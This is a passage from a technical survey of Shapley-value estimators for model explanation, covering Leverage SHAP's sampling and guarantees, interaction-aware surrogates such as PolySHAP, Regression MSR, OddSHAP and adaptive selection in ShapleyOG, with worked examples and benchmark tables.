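The full algorithm draws each coalition together with its complement and never draws the same pair twice:

1. Compute v(none) and v(all), and give each feature an equal share of the difference.
2. Find the number k for which m − 2 = Σ min(C(n, s), k), where the sum runs over the sizes from 1 to n − 1. This is the average number of coalitions to take from each size, capped at the number that exist.
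3. Include each complementary pair with probability min(1, k/C(n, s)), independently of the other pairs.
4. Give each included coalition the weight w(s) divided by that probability.
5. Subtract s equal shares from each v(S) − v(none), fit the deviations to the results by weighted least squares, and add the equal shares back.

For ten features and a budget of 100, k is 11.1. Sizes 1 and 9 have only ten coalitions each, so the sample includes them all. It includes about 11 of the 45 coalitions of size 2 and about 11 of the 252 of size 5. When the budget reaches 2ⁿ, the sample includes every coalition and the values are exact.

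Step 3 involves too many pairs to consider each one separately, so a program draws the number of coalitions for each size from a binomial distribution, then picks that many different coalitions at random. Sampling and fitting take time proportional to mn², which usually adds little to the time spent running the model.

Under step 3, the number of evaluations varies slightly around m. Musco and Witter's released code instead rounds the expected count for each size, so it uses exactly m evaluations when m is even. The proof requires the pairs to be independent, and rounding makes them dependent, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the code they tested. They believe the guarantee still holds, and a version with random counts had similar errors in their tests.

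### The guarantee

Musco and Witter's theorem concerns the total of the weighted squared gaps between v and the fitted function, over all coalitions. The Shapley values make this total as small as possible. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Leverage SHAP's estimates keep it within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum if the budget is

m = O( n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) )

where O( ) leaves out a constant factor. For fixed ε and δ, the budget grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

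The first term provides enough coalitions for the sampled rows to resemble the full table, so that no combination of features goes unmeasured. The second provides enough for the gaps to average out. This second term contains 1/δ because the proof bounds the average squared error and then applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average. Reducing δ, the chance of failure, from 10% to 1% multiplies the term by ten.

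The steps of the proof give 8n/(εδ) pairs for the second term, and the constant matters in practice. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the term comes to 9,600 pairs for 12 features, although only 2,047 exist. For 79 features it is 63,200 pairs, a tiny fraction of the total but far more than most users would evaluate. The theorem explains why the method can work with many features, but its bound is too high to be useful for choosing a budget.

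### From a good fit to accurate values

A user cares about errors in the SHAP values, not in the fit. To connect the two, Musco and Witter define γ as the smallest achievable total of squared gaps divided by the part of v that the Shapley deviations explain. It measures how badly a linear function fits v. Their corollary is

total squared error ≤ ε × γ × (φ₁² + … + φₙ²)

In the running example, the best fit has gaps of 3 for four coalitions, so the squared gaps add up to 36. The deviations of 2, 0 and −2 add up to 2 or −2 in four of the six coalitions and to 0 in the other two, so the squares of these sums add up to 16. All the weights are equal, so γ is 36/16, or 2.25.

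If γ is 0.4 and ε is 0.1, the squared error is at most 4% of the squared size of the SHAP values. If γ is 100, the same ε allows a squared error ten times their squared size, which is larger than the error from estimating zero for every feature. Keeping the same accuracy as γ grows requires reducing ε in inverse proportion, so the second term of the budget grows in proportion to γ.

An extreme case is a function of 20 features that equals 1 for a single coalition of ten features and 0 for the others. Each Shapley value is about 0.0000005 or −0.0000005, and γ is 184,755. If the sample misses that coalition, every sampled value is 0, so every estimate is 0 and the relative error is 100%. The theorem still holds, because no linear function fits much better than the zero function.

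Musco and Witter use functions of this kind to show that estimating every Shapley value to within a constant factor is NP-hard. Their corollary bounds only the combined error over all features, so the estimate for a feature with a small SHAP value can still have the wrong sign.

A large γ doesn't always mean large errors. If all the SHAP values are equal, the deviations are zero and γ is undefined, so the revised version of the corollary excludes this case. The corollary is also loose when the values are similar. In the running example with ε = 0.1, it bounds the squared error by 18.7, whereas an intermediate step of its proof gives a bound of 1.8.

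Calculating γ requires the value of every coalition, so a user can't check it before relying on a sample. Musco and Witter calculated it for predictions from their four smallest datasets. The median γ for each dataset ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, and at least three quarters of the predictions on each had a γ below 1. They also constructed functions of 10 to 16 features with different values of γ, and the error of every regression estimator rose as γ increased.

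### Tests on eight datasets

The experiments used gradient-boosted trees because TreeSHAP can compute exact values for comparison, even with many features. The figures below come from the conference version, Musco and Witter (2025). They are squared errors divided by the squared size of the exact values, averaged over 100 runs with a budget of 10n.

| Dataset (features) | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP package | Leverage SHAP |
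|---|---|---|---|
| California (8) | 0.0266 | 0.00342 | 0.000311 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.0553 | 0.0093 | 0.0023 |
| Adult (12) | 0.0673 | 0.00989 | 0.00477 |
| Correlated (60) | 0.0465 | 0.0117 | 0.00716 |
| Independent (60) | 0.0264 | 0.00474 | 0.00288 |
| NHANES (79) | 0.0604 | 0.00758 | 0.00532 |
| Communities (101) | 0.12 | 0.0233 | 0.0156 |

The eighth dataset, IRIS, has only four features, so the budget covered every coalition, which made both optimized methods exact. In the revised paper, the three Adult figures are 0.0596, 0.0104 and 0.00416.

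Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP halves the error of the SHAP package's KernelSHAP on average, over budgets from 5n to 160n. Small datasets account for much of this reduction, which exceeds 90% on California but averages about 35% on the four datasets with 60 or more features.

The revised paper also compares two estimators that both draw pairs with replacement and differ only in their sampling probabilities and the matching weights, which isolates the effect of leverage scores better. Leverage sampling reduced the mean error by 38% to 47% on the four large datasets, but by only 4% on Diabetes, 12% on California and 25% on Adult. On these small datasets, the package's KernelSHAP did worse than this simpler paired KernelSHAP, so part of Leverage SHAP's large advantage there comes from comparing it with a weak baseline. The package may have done worse because of a flaw that Olsen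 and Jullum found in its pairing, which affects models with an even number of features.

Pairing mattered more than the sampling probabilities. It reduced the error by a factor of about four or more at every budget short of full enumeration. Avoiding repeated draws typically halved the error on small datasets and had little effect on large ones.

All the models in these tests were tree ensembles. According to the revised paper, the trees were at most four levels deep, so no interaction could involve more than four features. Independent tests on neural networks came later.

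### Tests with noisy evaluations

In practice, v(S) is often an estimate, because the program averages the model's output over a limited number of background rows. To imitate this, Musco and Witter added random noise to every v(S) and repeated the tests at a budget of 10n.

In the conference version, Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP did best in all settings. But in their revised results, it was the best of the three main methods on every dataset with m below 2ⁿ only when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. At 0.5 and above, it was close to the package's KernelSHAP, which was slightly ahead in some settings on California, Adult and NHANES.

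### Later bounds for KernelSHAP

In 2025, Tyler Chen and others published *A unified framework for provably efficient algorithms to estimate Shapley values*, which covers both KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP. Musco and Witter acknowledge in their revision that the framework provides finite-budget guarantees for KernelSHAP too, so having one no longer sets Leverage SHAP apart. They now say only that no such guarantees for KernelSHAP were known when they first submitted their paper.

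Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, derive a bound for unbiased KernelSHAP and other unbiased estimators that average weighted values of v. If no value of v exceeds C in size, then

(4nDC² / ε²) × log(2/δ)

evaluations keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the square root of the total squared error, not a relative increase in the gaps. The chance of failure enters only through a logarithm, so reducing it from 10% to 1% raises the budget by about 77% instead of tenfold.

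D depends on how often the estimator draws each coalition size. If qₛ is the probability of size s, Li and colleagues' formula for Shapley values simplifies to

D = Σ 1 / [ qₛ × s × (n − s) ]

KernelSHAP's probabilities and Leverage SHAP's equal probabilities give exactly the same D. D is 5.1 for ten features and 10.3 for 100, and it grows roughly as 2 log n. This bound therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule for the unbiased estimator.

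Li and colleagues prove that the best probabilities lie between those of the two rules and are proportional to 1/√[s(n − s)]. With ten features, the probability is 15.1% for size 1 and 9.0% for size 5. With these probabilities, D never exceeds π² (about 9.9) for any number of features. The required budget is 4% smaller than under either of the other rules for ten features, and 21% smaller for 100.

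The bound is still conservative. For a model with 20 features, outputs between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about 182,000 evaluations. The bound is also for unbiased estimators, which are usually less accurate than regression. Li and colleagues note that biased estimators can do much better in practice, and that there was no theoretical explanation for this.

Their algorithm, Adalina, narrows this difference by subtracting from v a second function whose Shapley values are all zero. This leaves the answer unchanged and reduces the variance if the second function resembles v. The simplest such function is a constant. In the running example, one draw of unbiased KernelSHAP has a total variance of 239 over the three features. Subtracting 5.5, the average of the six coalition values, reduces it to 57.5, compared with 36 for ordinary KernelSHAP. Adalina uses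 the coalitions it samples to learn what to subtract, and its memory use grows linearly with n, whereas regression needs an n × n matrix.

The same theory shows that pairing always helps an unbiased estimator if the product of v(S) and the value of S's complement is positive on average, and that it can still help if that average is slightly negative. In the earlier counterexample, 4a + 2b + 3c − 4.5, every coalition and its complement have opposite values, so the average is too far below zero for pairing to help.

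### What determines the leading error

In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe averaging and regression estimators with one formula. To a first approximation, each estimator behaves as if it took the Shapley values of a surrogate h for v and used the sampled coalitions to correct for the difference v(S) − h(S). Its leading error depends only on the sampling probabilities and on how closely h matches v.

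Unbiased KernelSHAP sets h to zero. Ordinary KernelSHAP implicitly sets h to the linear function it fits, so its error depends only on the gaps.

The approach also helps explain the tests of Leverage SHAP. Let Gₛ be the average squared gap among coalitions of size s. For coalitions drawn with replacement, the leading error of each method is proportional to one of these products:

- KernelSHAP: Σ 1/[s(n − s)] × Σ Gₛ
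- Leverage SHAP: (n − 1) × Σ Gₛ/[s(n − s)]

If the gaps are equally large at every coalition size, the two products are equal. Independent noise produces gaps like this, which fits the near tie in the noisiest tests. Leverage SHAP has the smaller error if the gaps are larger at middle sizes, which is plausible for real models because the fit must match v exactly for the empty and full coalitions.

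As an illustration, if Gₛ is proportional to s(n − s), the products imply that leverage sampling reduces the error by 38% for 60 features and 13% for ten. In the comparison that changed only the sampling, the measured reductions were 38% and 40% on the two datasets with 60 features, and 4% with ten features. KernelSHAP's probabilities would work better for a model with unusually large gaps for the smallest and largest subsets, so neither rule is best for every model.

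Liu, Lee and colleagues show that their approximation is accurate once the budget exceeds n by a factor that grows as a power of log n. They use it to design a two-stage estimator, EASE. EASE first fits a surrogate to a pilot sample and identifies the coalitions that surrogate fits badly. It then samples more from those coalitions and chooses a new surrogate to minimize the leading error. To keep the correction unbiased, it fits the surrogate on one part of the data and applies it to another. Liu, Lee and colleagues report lower error than existing estimators with the same number of evaluations.

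### Leverage weights in Owen sampling

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) applies similar weights outside regression. It starts from Guillermo Owen's 1972 formula, which is also the basis of the newest tree algorithms. *Owen sampling* estimates a feature's expected marginal contribution at several values of p, the probability that each other feature is present, and combines the results.

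At a given p, simple random sampling mostly produces coalitions with close to p(n − 1) of the other features. To cover more sizes, Liu, Parilina and Zhao weight each size by 1/C(n − 1, s), then reweight the sampled contributions to undo the change. They use 11 equally spaced values of p for up to 20 features and 21 values for more than 20 features, and combine the results with Simpson's rule, a formula for approximating an average over a range.

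The weights resemble leverage scores but don't come from a regression, so Musco and Witter's theorem doesn't apply. Covering all sizes evenly can also waste draws. With 21 features and p = 1/2, the rule spreads its draws equally over coalition sizes from 0 to 20 other features, so 57% of the draws go to sizes that carry only 4% of the weight in the estimate. Liu, Parilina and Zhao describe their estimate at each p as approximate, not unbiased, and they don't adjust the final values to sum to the correct total because they need only a ranking.

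Their value function, v(S), is also different. It is the accuracy (R² or F1 score) of a model retrained on the features in S, so the results describe a dataset rather than a single prediction. On a 15-feature dataset about the strength of building materials, the method was 47 times faster than exact calculation for one type of model and ranked the seven most important features in the same order.

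Liu, Parilina and Zhao scored each ranking by removing features from the top down, retraining the model each time, and measuring how quickly its performance fell. On a crime dataset with 121 features, their method scored higher than Leverage SHAP for both types of model, 0.201 against 0.191 and 0.241 against 0.199. These scores don't show that its estimates were closer to Shapley values, because a ranking that departs from the exact values can score higher than they do. On the Adult data, for example, the method scored 0.0732 with one model, while the exact Shapley values scored 0.0700.

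## Regression with interactions and trees (2025 to 2026)

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP approximate v with a sum of one term per feature, so their sampling error depends on how much that sum differs from v. Choosing coalitions more carefully reduces the error this difference causes but doesn't remove the difference. The larger a model's interactions, the more evaluations a linear fit needs for the same accuracy.

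Several estimators published since 2025 use polynomials or tree ensembles as surrogates, because these can include interactions and their Shapley values are still quick to compute. However, a surrogate's Shapley values may not match those of v. If a tree ensemble misrepresents v, its Shapley values can be wrong even after v has been evaluated on every coalition. The new estimators differ mainly in how they prevent this.

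### Adding interaction terms to KernelSHAP

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, keep KernelSHAP's regression and add a term for each of a chosen set of interactions. The fitted function is

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ β(i) + Σ β(T)

where the first sum runs over the features in S, and the second over the chosen interactions T whose features are all in S. The regression uses the Shapley kernel, and the β coefficients must add up to v(all) − v(none). Each interaction's coefficient is then split equally among its features:

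φᵢ = β(i) + Σ β(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over the chosen interactions that include i. The equal split is the Shapley value of a term that counts only when all the features in T are present.

Suppose a program in the running example has evaluated only the empty coalition, the full coalition, and A, B and C each alone. The estimates then depend on which terms the regression includes.

| Terms in the regression | Fitted coefficients | A | B | C |
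|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only (KernelSHAP) | 6, 4, 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Features and AB | 4, 2, 3 and 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Features and AC | 4, 2, 3 and 6 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The regression can represent the model perfectly if it includes the AB term, and three coalitions are then enough to compute the exact Shapley values. If it includes the AC term instead, it attributes the extra 6 to the wrong pair, and its estimates are worse than KernelSHAP's.

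If the program evaluates all six coalitions, PolySHAP gives the exact values even with the wrong interaction. The regression with the AC term returns coefficients of 5.5, 5 and 1.5 for the features and 3 for AC, and splitting the 3 equally between A and C gives 7, 5 and 3. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this happens for any choice of interactions, so PolySHAP is consistent.

A least-squares fit finds the function nearest to v in a set of allowed functions, and PolySHAP's set includes the linear functions. If a lamp hangs above a table with a line drawn on it, the point on the line nearest to the lamp is also the one nearest to the spot directly below the lamp. In the same way, the linear function nearest to v is also the one nearest to PolySHAP's fit, so v and the fit have the same Shapley values.

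The same paper proves that k-ADD-SHAP, an earlier interaction method, converges for interactions of any size. Previous proofs covered only interactions of two and three features.

The main cost of PolySHAP is the number of coefficients.

| Features | No interactions | All pairs | All pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 |
| 60 | 60 | 1,830 | 36,050 |
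| 101 | 101 | 5,151 | 171,801 |

PolySHAP's algorithm requires more sampled coalitions than coefficients. The time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of coefficients, so with 20 features, adding all pairs makes solving it take about 110 times as long. Musco and Witter's accuracy guarantee still applies, but with the number of coefficients in place of the number of features. A polynomial with more terms has smaller gaps, but finding the best fit requires a larger sample.

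With many features, PolySHAP can include only some of the interactions of a given size. It has no procedure for detecting which ones matter, and Fumagalli and colleagues suggest developing one as future work.

### Pairing already covers interactions between two features

Paired KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition together with its complement. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that it gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all two-feature interactions, provided the sample is large enough to determine all of PolySHAP's coefficients, so adding those interactions to the regression is unnecessary. Mayer and Wüthrich's earlier result, that paired KernelSHAP is exact when no interaction involves more than two features, follows immediately. The theorem also covers models with larger interactions, for which both methods have the same error.

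The proof depends on how an interaction term behaves under pairing. Let the symbols i and j equal 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Then

(both present) = i/2 + j/2 − (exactly one present)/2

The last term is the same for a coalition and its complement, because if exactly one of the two features is in S, exactly one is outside it. The regression estimates a feature's value by comparing coalitions that contain it with coalitions that don't. A coalition and its complement are on opposite sides of that comparison with equal weight, so any term that is equal for both cancels. This leaves half of the interaction for i and half for j, as PolySHAP would have split it.

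KernelSHAP gets this benefit with far fewer coalitions, since it can start with n + 1 evaluations. When coalitions are sampled in pairs, PolySHAP is therefore useful only if it includes interactions among three or more features.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on 15 models with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 predictions from each. The models were random forests for tabular data and neural networks for images and text. Without pairing, adding interactions consistently reduced the error once the budget was large enough. With pairing, PolySHAP with all triples was the most accurate method on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, it could include only a few of the triples, and the improvement was modest.

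### Separating v into a surrogate and a remainder

Regression MSR, from Witter and colleagues, accepts any surrogate whose Shapley values are quick to compute. For any function f, v is the sum of f and the remainder v − f, so additivity gives

φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f)

The program fits f to sampled values of v and computes φ(f) exactly. It then estimates φ(v − f) from sampled coalitions by maximum sample reuse (MSR), which uses each evaluation in the estimate for every feature.

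In the running example, if f = 4a + 2b + 3c, the program computes the values 4, 2 and 3 exactly. It only has to estimate the values of the remainder, 6ab, which are 3, 3 and 0.

Maximum sample reuse is inaccurate when the values it averages are large, so a surrogate that leaves a small remainder reduces its variance. The last column gives the variance of a single draw for A when all eight coalitions are equally likely.

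| Surrogate f | Shapley values of f | Shapley values of v − f | Variance for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 3 | 233 |
| 4a + 2b + 3c | 4, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 0 | 31 |
| 7a + 5b + 3c | 7, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 20 |
| 4a + 2b + 3c + 6ab | 7, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The estimates are correct on average in every row, because whatever f leaves out remains in v − f. A poor surrogate f increases the variance but causes no bias, as long as the choice of f doesn't depend on the coalitions used to estimate v − f.

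### Cross-fitting

The simplest version of Regression MSR breaks that condition because it uses the same coalitions to fit f and to estimate the remainder. Fitting brings f closer to v on the sampled coalitions, so the remainders there are smaller than elsewhere. In the extreme case, a large tree ensemble reproduces every sampled value, so all the sampled remainders are zero and the method returns φ(f), however wrong f is on other coalitions.

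*Cross-fitting* separates the two uses of the data:

1. Divide the sampled coalitions into k parts. Witter and colleagues use ten.
2. Fit a surrogate to nine of the parts and compute its Shapley values.
3. Estimate the Shapley values of the remainder from the tenth part, and add them.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the ten results.

Each surrogate is fitted without its held-out part, so it is a fixed function with respect to that part. The estimate of its remainder is therefore unbiased, and so is the average of the ten results. Each coalition's value of v helps to fit nine surrogates and to correct the tenth.

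When coalitions are drawn without repeats, f is never trained on a held-out coalition, so the held-out remainders tend to be larger than average. Treating them as typical of all coalitions would bring back a bias. For example, if there are 100 coalitions of some size, with 40 in the training parts and 10 held out, the program adds the 40 known remainders as they are and counts each held-out remainder six times to represent the other 60 coalitions.

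Witter and colleagues also prove an error bound for independent draws that may repeat. With a budget of k²n/(εδ) evaluations, the squared error stays below ε times a weighted total of the squared gaps between v and the worst of the k surrogates, with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 20 features, k = 10 parts and ε = δ = 0.1, this is 200,000 evaluations, too many for the theorem to help much in choosing a budget. With two parts it is 8,000. The theorem requires fewer evaluations when there are fewer parts, but using more parts leaves more data for fitting each surrogate.

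### Why the simplest linear version is Leverage SHAP

With a linear surrogate and no cross-fitting, the correction for the remainder is always zero. The sample of A, B, C and AB illustrates this. KernelSHAP's estimates from that sample were 6.4, 4.4 and 4.2. The last column shows each gap multiplied by the weight that maximum sample reuse gives the coalition when estimating A.

| Coalition | v | Fitted value | Gap | Weight for A | Product |
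|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6.4 | −2.4 | 1/3 | −0.8 |
| B | 2 | 4.4 | −2.4 | −1/6 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 4.2 | −1.2 | −1/6 | 0.2 |
| AB | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 1/6 | 0.2 |

The products add up to zero, as they do for B and C. Let xᵢ be 1 if feature i is in the coalition and 0 if not, and let s be the coalition's size. Least squares chooses the coefficients so that, for every feature, the weighted gaps multiplied by xᵢ − s/n add up to zero. Otherwise, raising or lowering that feature's coefficient would improve the fit. For Shapley values, the weights in maximum sample reuse, divided by the regression weight, are proportional to xᵢ − s/n. The correction is therefore a sum that the fit has already set to zero.

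Only the coefficients of the linear fit remain. If the program samples coalitions by leverage, these coefficients are Leverage SHAP's estimates. Witter and colleagues call the cross-fitted version of Leverage SHAP *Linear MSR*. Linear MSR is unbiased, but its average error over eight datasets was 17% higher than Leverage SHAP's. In Covert and Lee's tests, making KernelSHAP unbiased increased its error far more.

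### Trees as the surrogate

*Tree MSR* uses XGBoost to fit a tree ensemble as the surrogate. The trees take as input ones and zeros that record which features are present, rather than the features' values. An exact algorithm for interventional SHAP values then computes φ(f) by explaining a row of ones against a reference row of zeros.

Witter and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets with a budget of 40n coalitions. These are the average squared errors relative to the squared size of the exact values, in millionths.

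| Dataset | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Linear MSR | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,570 | 543 | 829 | 17.4 |
| Forest fires | 69.5 | 78.7 | 55.4 | 29.4 |
| Real estate | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Bike sharing | 2,810 | 1,910 | 2,200 | 620 |
| Breast cancer | 2,300 | 973 | 1,030 | 314 |
| Independent | 150 | 78.9 | 95.4 | 70.6 |
| NHANES | 13.1 | 9.29 | 8.37 | 0.033 |
| Communities | 91.5 | 64.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
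| Mean | 876 | 457 | 535 | 135 |

Tree MSR's mean error is 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. These ratios depend mostly on the three datasets with the largest errors. On individual datasets, Tree MSR's error ranges from about 280 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on NHANES to 1.5 times higher on real estate.

NHANES is one of four datasets with 30 or more features, and the models explained on these four were random forests. A tree ensemble is well suited to imitating another tree ensemble, so tests on neural networks matter more for judging the method in general.

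The result also depends on the number of sampled coalitions. With few samples, Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP because the trees have too little data to learn v. As the number grows, a linear surrogate stops improving once it has found the best linear fit, while the trees continue to learn interactions. These tests used 10n to 640n coalitions, and Tree MSR's advantage over Leverage SHAP was larger at high sample counts than at 40n.

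Cross-fitting improves accuracy more for trees than for linear surrogates. For Shapley values at 40n, it reduced Tree MSR's mean error by 43% on the small datasets and 53% on the large ones. It also made the program take 5.5 to 7.7 times as long to run, because it trains ten ensembles instead of one. The extra time hardly matters for a model that takes seconds per prediction, but for a fast model, training the ensembles could take longer than evaluating the model.

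### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX, which Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, designed for large language models, also fits boosted trees to sampled values of v. Its features are the words, sentences or image patches in an input, often several hundred of them, and it removes one by replacing it with a mask. It then works as follows:

1. Mask random sets of features, with every set equally likely, and record the model's outputs.
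2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the mask.
3. Rewrite the trees as a *Fourier series*, a sum of terms for different sets of features.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.
5. Refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The Fourier term for a set T equals 1 if the coalition contains an even number of T's features and −1 if it contains an odd number. Shapley values can be computed directly from the coefficients of these terms.

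Trees suit this task because interactions in language models are often hierarchical. If three words have a strong joint effect, pairs of them usually do too, so a tree can find the larger interaction by splitting on one word after another. Butler and colleagues took the largest interactions in sentiment-analysis and image-captioning models and removed one feature at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest interactions.

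ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new random masks about 15% to 25% better than a lasso regression without interactions. It needed about a tenth as many model runs to match SPEX, an earlier method that searches for interactions directly.

These results measure how well the surrogate fits v, not the error in its Shapley values. A random mask of 256 words nearly always leaves between 100 and 156 of them, while the Shapley formula gives equal weight to every coalition size. A surrogate can therefore predict random masks well and still be wrong about the small and large coalitions that Shapley values depend on.

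ProxySPEX also doesn't correct for the remainder, so its Shapley values can stay wrong no matter how many coalitions it evaluates. Witter and colleagues report that it is more accurate than KernelSHAP at budgets up to about 5n and less accurate at larger ones. It therefore does best at small budgets, where Tree MSR does badly.

### The part of v that changes sign

The proof about pairing is a special case of a more general fact. Any value function is the sum of an *odd* part, which changes sign when one replaces a coalition with its complement, and an *even* part, which stays the same:

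- odd part of v(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2
- even part of v(S) = [ v(S) + v(complement of S) ] / 2

Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the value function v. An even function gives each coalition the same value as its complement. When feature i joins coalition S in one order of the features, it contributes v(S with i) − v(S). In the reverse order, i joins the features that came after it in the first order, and together they form the complement of S. For an even function, i's contribution in the reverse order is therefore v(S) − v(S with i). The two contributions cancel, and the two orders are equally likely, so every Shapley value of an even function is zero.

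This is the split for the running example:

| Coalition and complement | Values of v | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, ABC | 0, 15 | −7.5, 7.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| A, BC | 4, 5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| B, AC | 2, 7 | −2.5, 2.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| C, AB | 3, 12 | −4.5, 4.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

The odd part is exactly 7a + 5b + 3c − 7.5. It has no interactions, and its coefficients are the Shapley values. The even part contains everything a linear function can't reproduce.

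Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that paired sampling separates a regression into two independent fits, one to the odd part of the function and one to the even part. Only the odd fit affects the Shapley values. The PolySHAP paper had reported that, under paired sampling, including four-feature interactions gave the same estimates as stopping at three. It had also conjectured, and the new theorem proves, that the same holds for every odd maximum interaction size and the even size after it.

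### OddSHAP

The same paper introduces OddSHAP, an estimator that fits only the odd part. PolySHAP's terms are unsuitable for this because a product such as ab is partly odd and partly even, whereas each Fourier term is entirely one or the other. The sign of the Fourier term for a feature set T depends on whether the coalition contains an even or odd number of T's features. Replacing the coalition with its complement flips the sign only when T has an odd number of features.

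The Fourier term for a set T with an odd number of features goes from 1 for the empty coalition to −1 for the full one. Shapley values divide this change of −2 equally among the features in T, so a coefficient of −3 on a set of three features adds 2 to each feature's Shapley value.

Even without the pairs, there are too many terms, because 20 features have 1,140 triples. OddSHAP therefore fits boosted trees first and uses ProxySPEX to select the largest odd terms. It then discards the trees and estimates the coefficients of those terms by regression. Like PolySHAP, it is consistent whichever interactions it selects, so its estimates still converge to the true Shapley values if the trees miss important terms.

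Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators at about 100n evaluations. The table gives the errors of three of them as multiples of Leverage SHAP's error, calculated from the reported averages.

| Model (features) | PolySHAP with triples | Regression MSR with trees | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (14) | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Estate (15) | 0.0009 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| ViT16 (16) | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
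| Cancer (30) | 1.25 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| IL60 (60) | | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| CG60 (60) | | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| NHANES (79) | | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime (101) | | 0.75 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP had the lowest error of the 11 estimators on the four models with 60 or more features and the second lowest on the others. Regression MSR was more accurate than Leverage SHAP on the two neural networks, DistilBERT (text) and ViT16 (images), but less accurate on Cancer and CG60. PolySHAP reduced the error by a factor of about a thousand on Estate but did not reduce it on the neural networks. Interactions among three features apparently account for most of the odd part in some models and little of it in others.

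The comparison also included a tree surrogate without correction for the remainder. Its error was 1.4 to 12 times that of Regression MSR across all eight models.

### Choosing the next coalition

All of these estimators choose coalitions by a rule that treats every feature alike and ignores the values of v observed so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator of the same name, a faster version of ShaplEIG that uses earlier results to choose the next pair of coalitions.

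Its surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a model that gives each coalition a predicted value and an uncertainty. Predictions for new coalitions depend most on similar coalitions already evaluated. The method learns a factor between 0 and 1 for each feature from the data. A factor near 1 means that adding or removing the feature hardly changes v. The similarity of two coalitions is the product of the factors for the features on which they differ. If A has a factor of 0.5 and C has a factor of 0.9, coalitions that differ only in A and C have a similarity of 0.45.

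Shapley values are weighted sums of values of v, so the Gaussian process also gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each of them. ShapleyOG scores a possible pair of coalitions by its *expected information gain*, the amount by which evaluating the pair would reduce the joint uncertainty about all the Shapley values. The score increases with

V / (V − Q)

where V is the variance of the pair's odd value, and Q is the part of V that would disappear if one knew the Shapley values.

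Suppose one pair has a variance of 9 that would fall to 8 if the Shapley values were known, and another has a variance of 4 that would fall to 1. The ratios are 1.125 and 4, so ShapleyOG evaluates the second pair. The first pair is more uncertain, but most of its uncertainty is unrelated to the Shapley values.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Evaluate the empty and full coalitions, every single feature, and the complement of every single feature.
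2. Fit the Gaussian process to the odd part of the observed values.
3. Draw 10,240 coalitions that haven't been evaluated, in complementary pairs, and score each pair.
4. Evaluate the pair with the highest score and update the other scores. Repeat until the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, then return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, fit the process once more and return the Shapley values with their uncertainties.

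Between refits, the scores depend on which coalitions the program has evaluated but not on their values. The values affect the choice only through the similarity factors, which change at each refit.

ShaplEIG normally refits after every evaluation and models both the odd and even parts of v. Rundel and colleagues prove that, for given similarity factors, fitting the odd part alone gives the same Shapley estimates, uncertainties and scores from half as many observations. ShapleyOG fits only the odd part, refits less often and uses faster formulas, which made it 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG. On a crime dataset with 101 features and 2,048 evaluations, the time spent on everything except evaluating v fell from 18 hours to under a minute. Its average error over all the models was about the same as ShaplEIG's.

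### When adaptive selection saves time

Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 models with 13 to 111 features, including image and language models, a neural network for tabular data and boosted trees. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at each budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, across the 14 models with results at every budget. It sometimes matched the accuracy of OddSHAP, the next best method, with about half as many evaluations.

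These comparisons aren't independent of one another. R. Teal Witter co-authored the papers that introduced Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR, PolySHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, and each paper reports that its new method does best in at least some settings.

Choosing coalitions this carefully takes time. For 111 features, ShapleyOG's own calculations take less than a minute for 1,024 evaluations, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger models. If each evaluation of v takes 0.01 seconds, 8,192 evaluations take only 82 seconds, and OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more per evaluation, ShapleyOG had the lower average error for the same total time. With 100 background rows, a model that runs 1,000 times a second takes 0.1 seconds per evaluation, because each coalition requires 100 runs.

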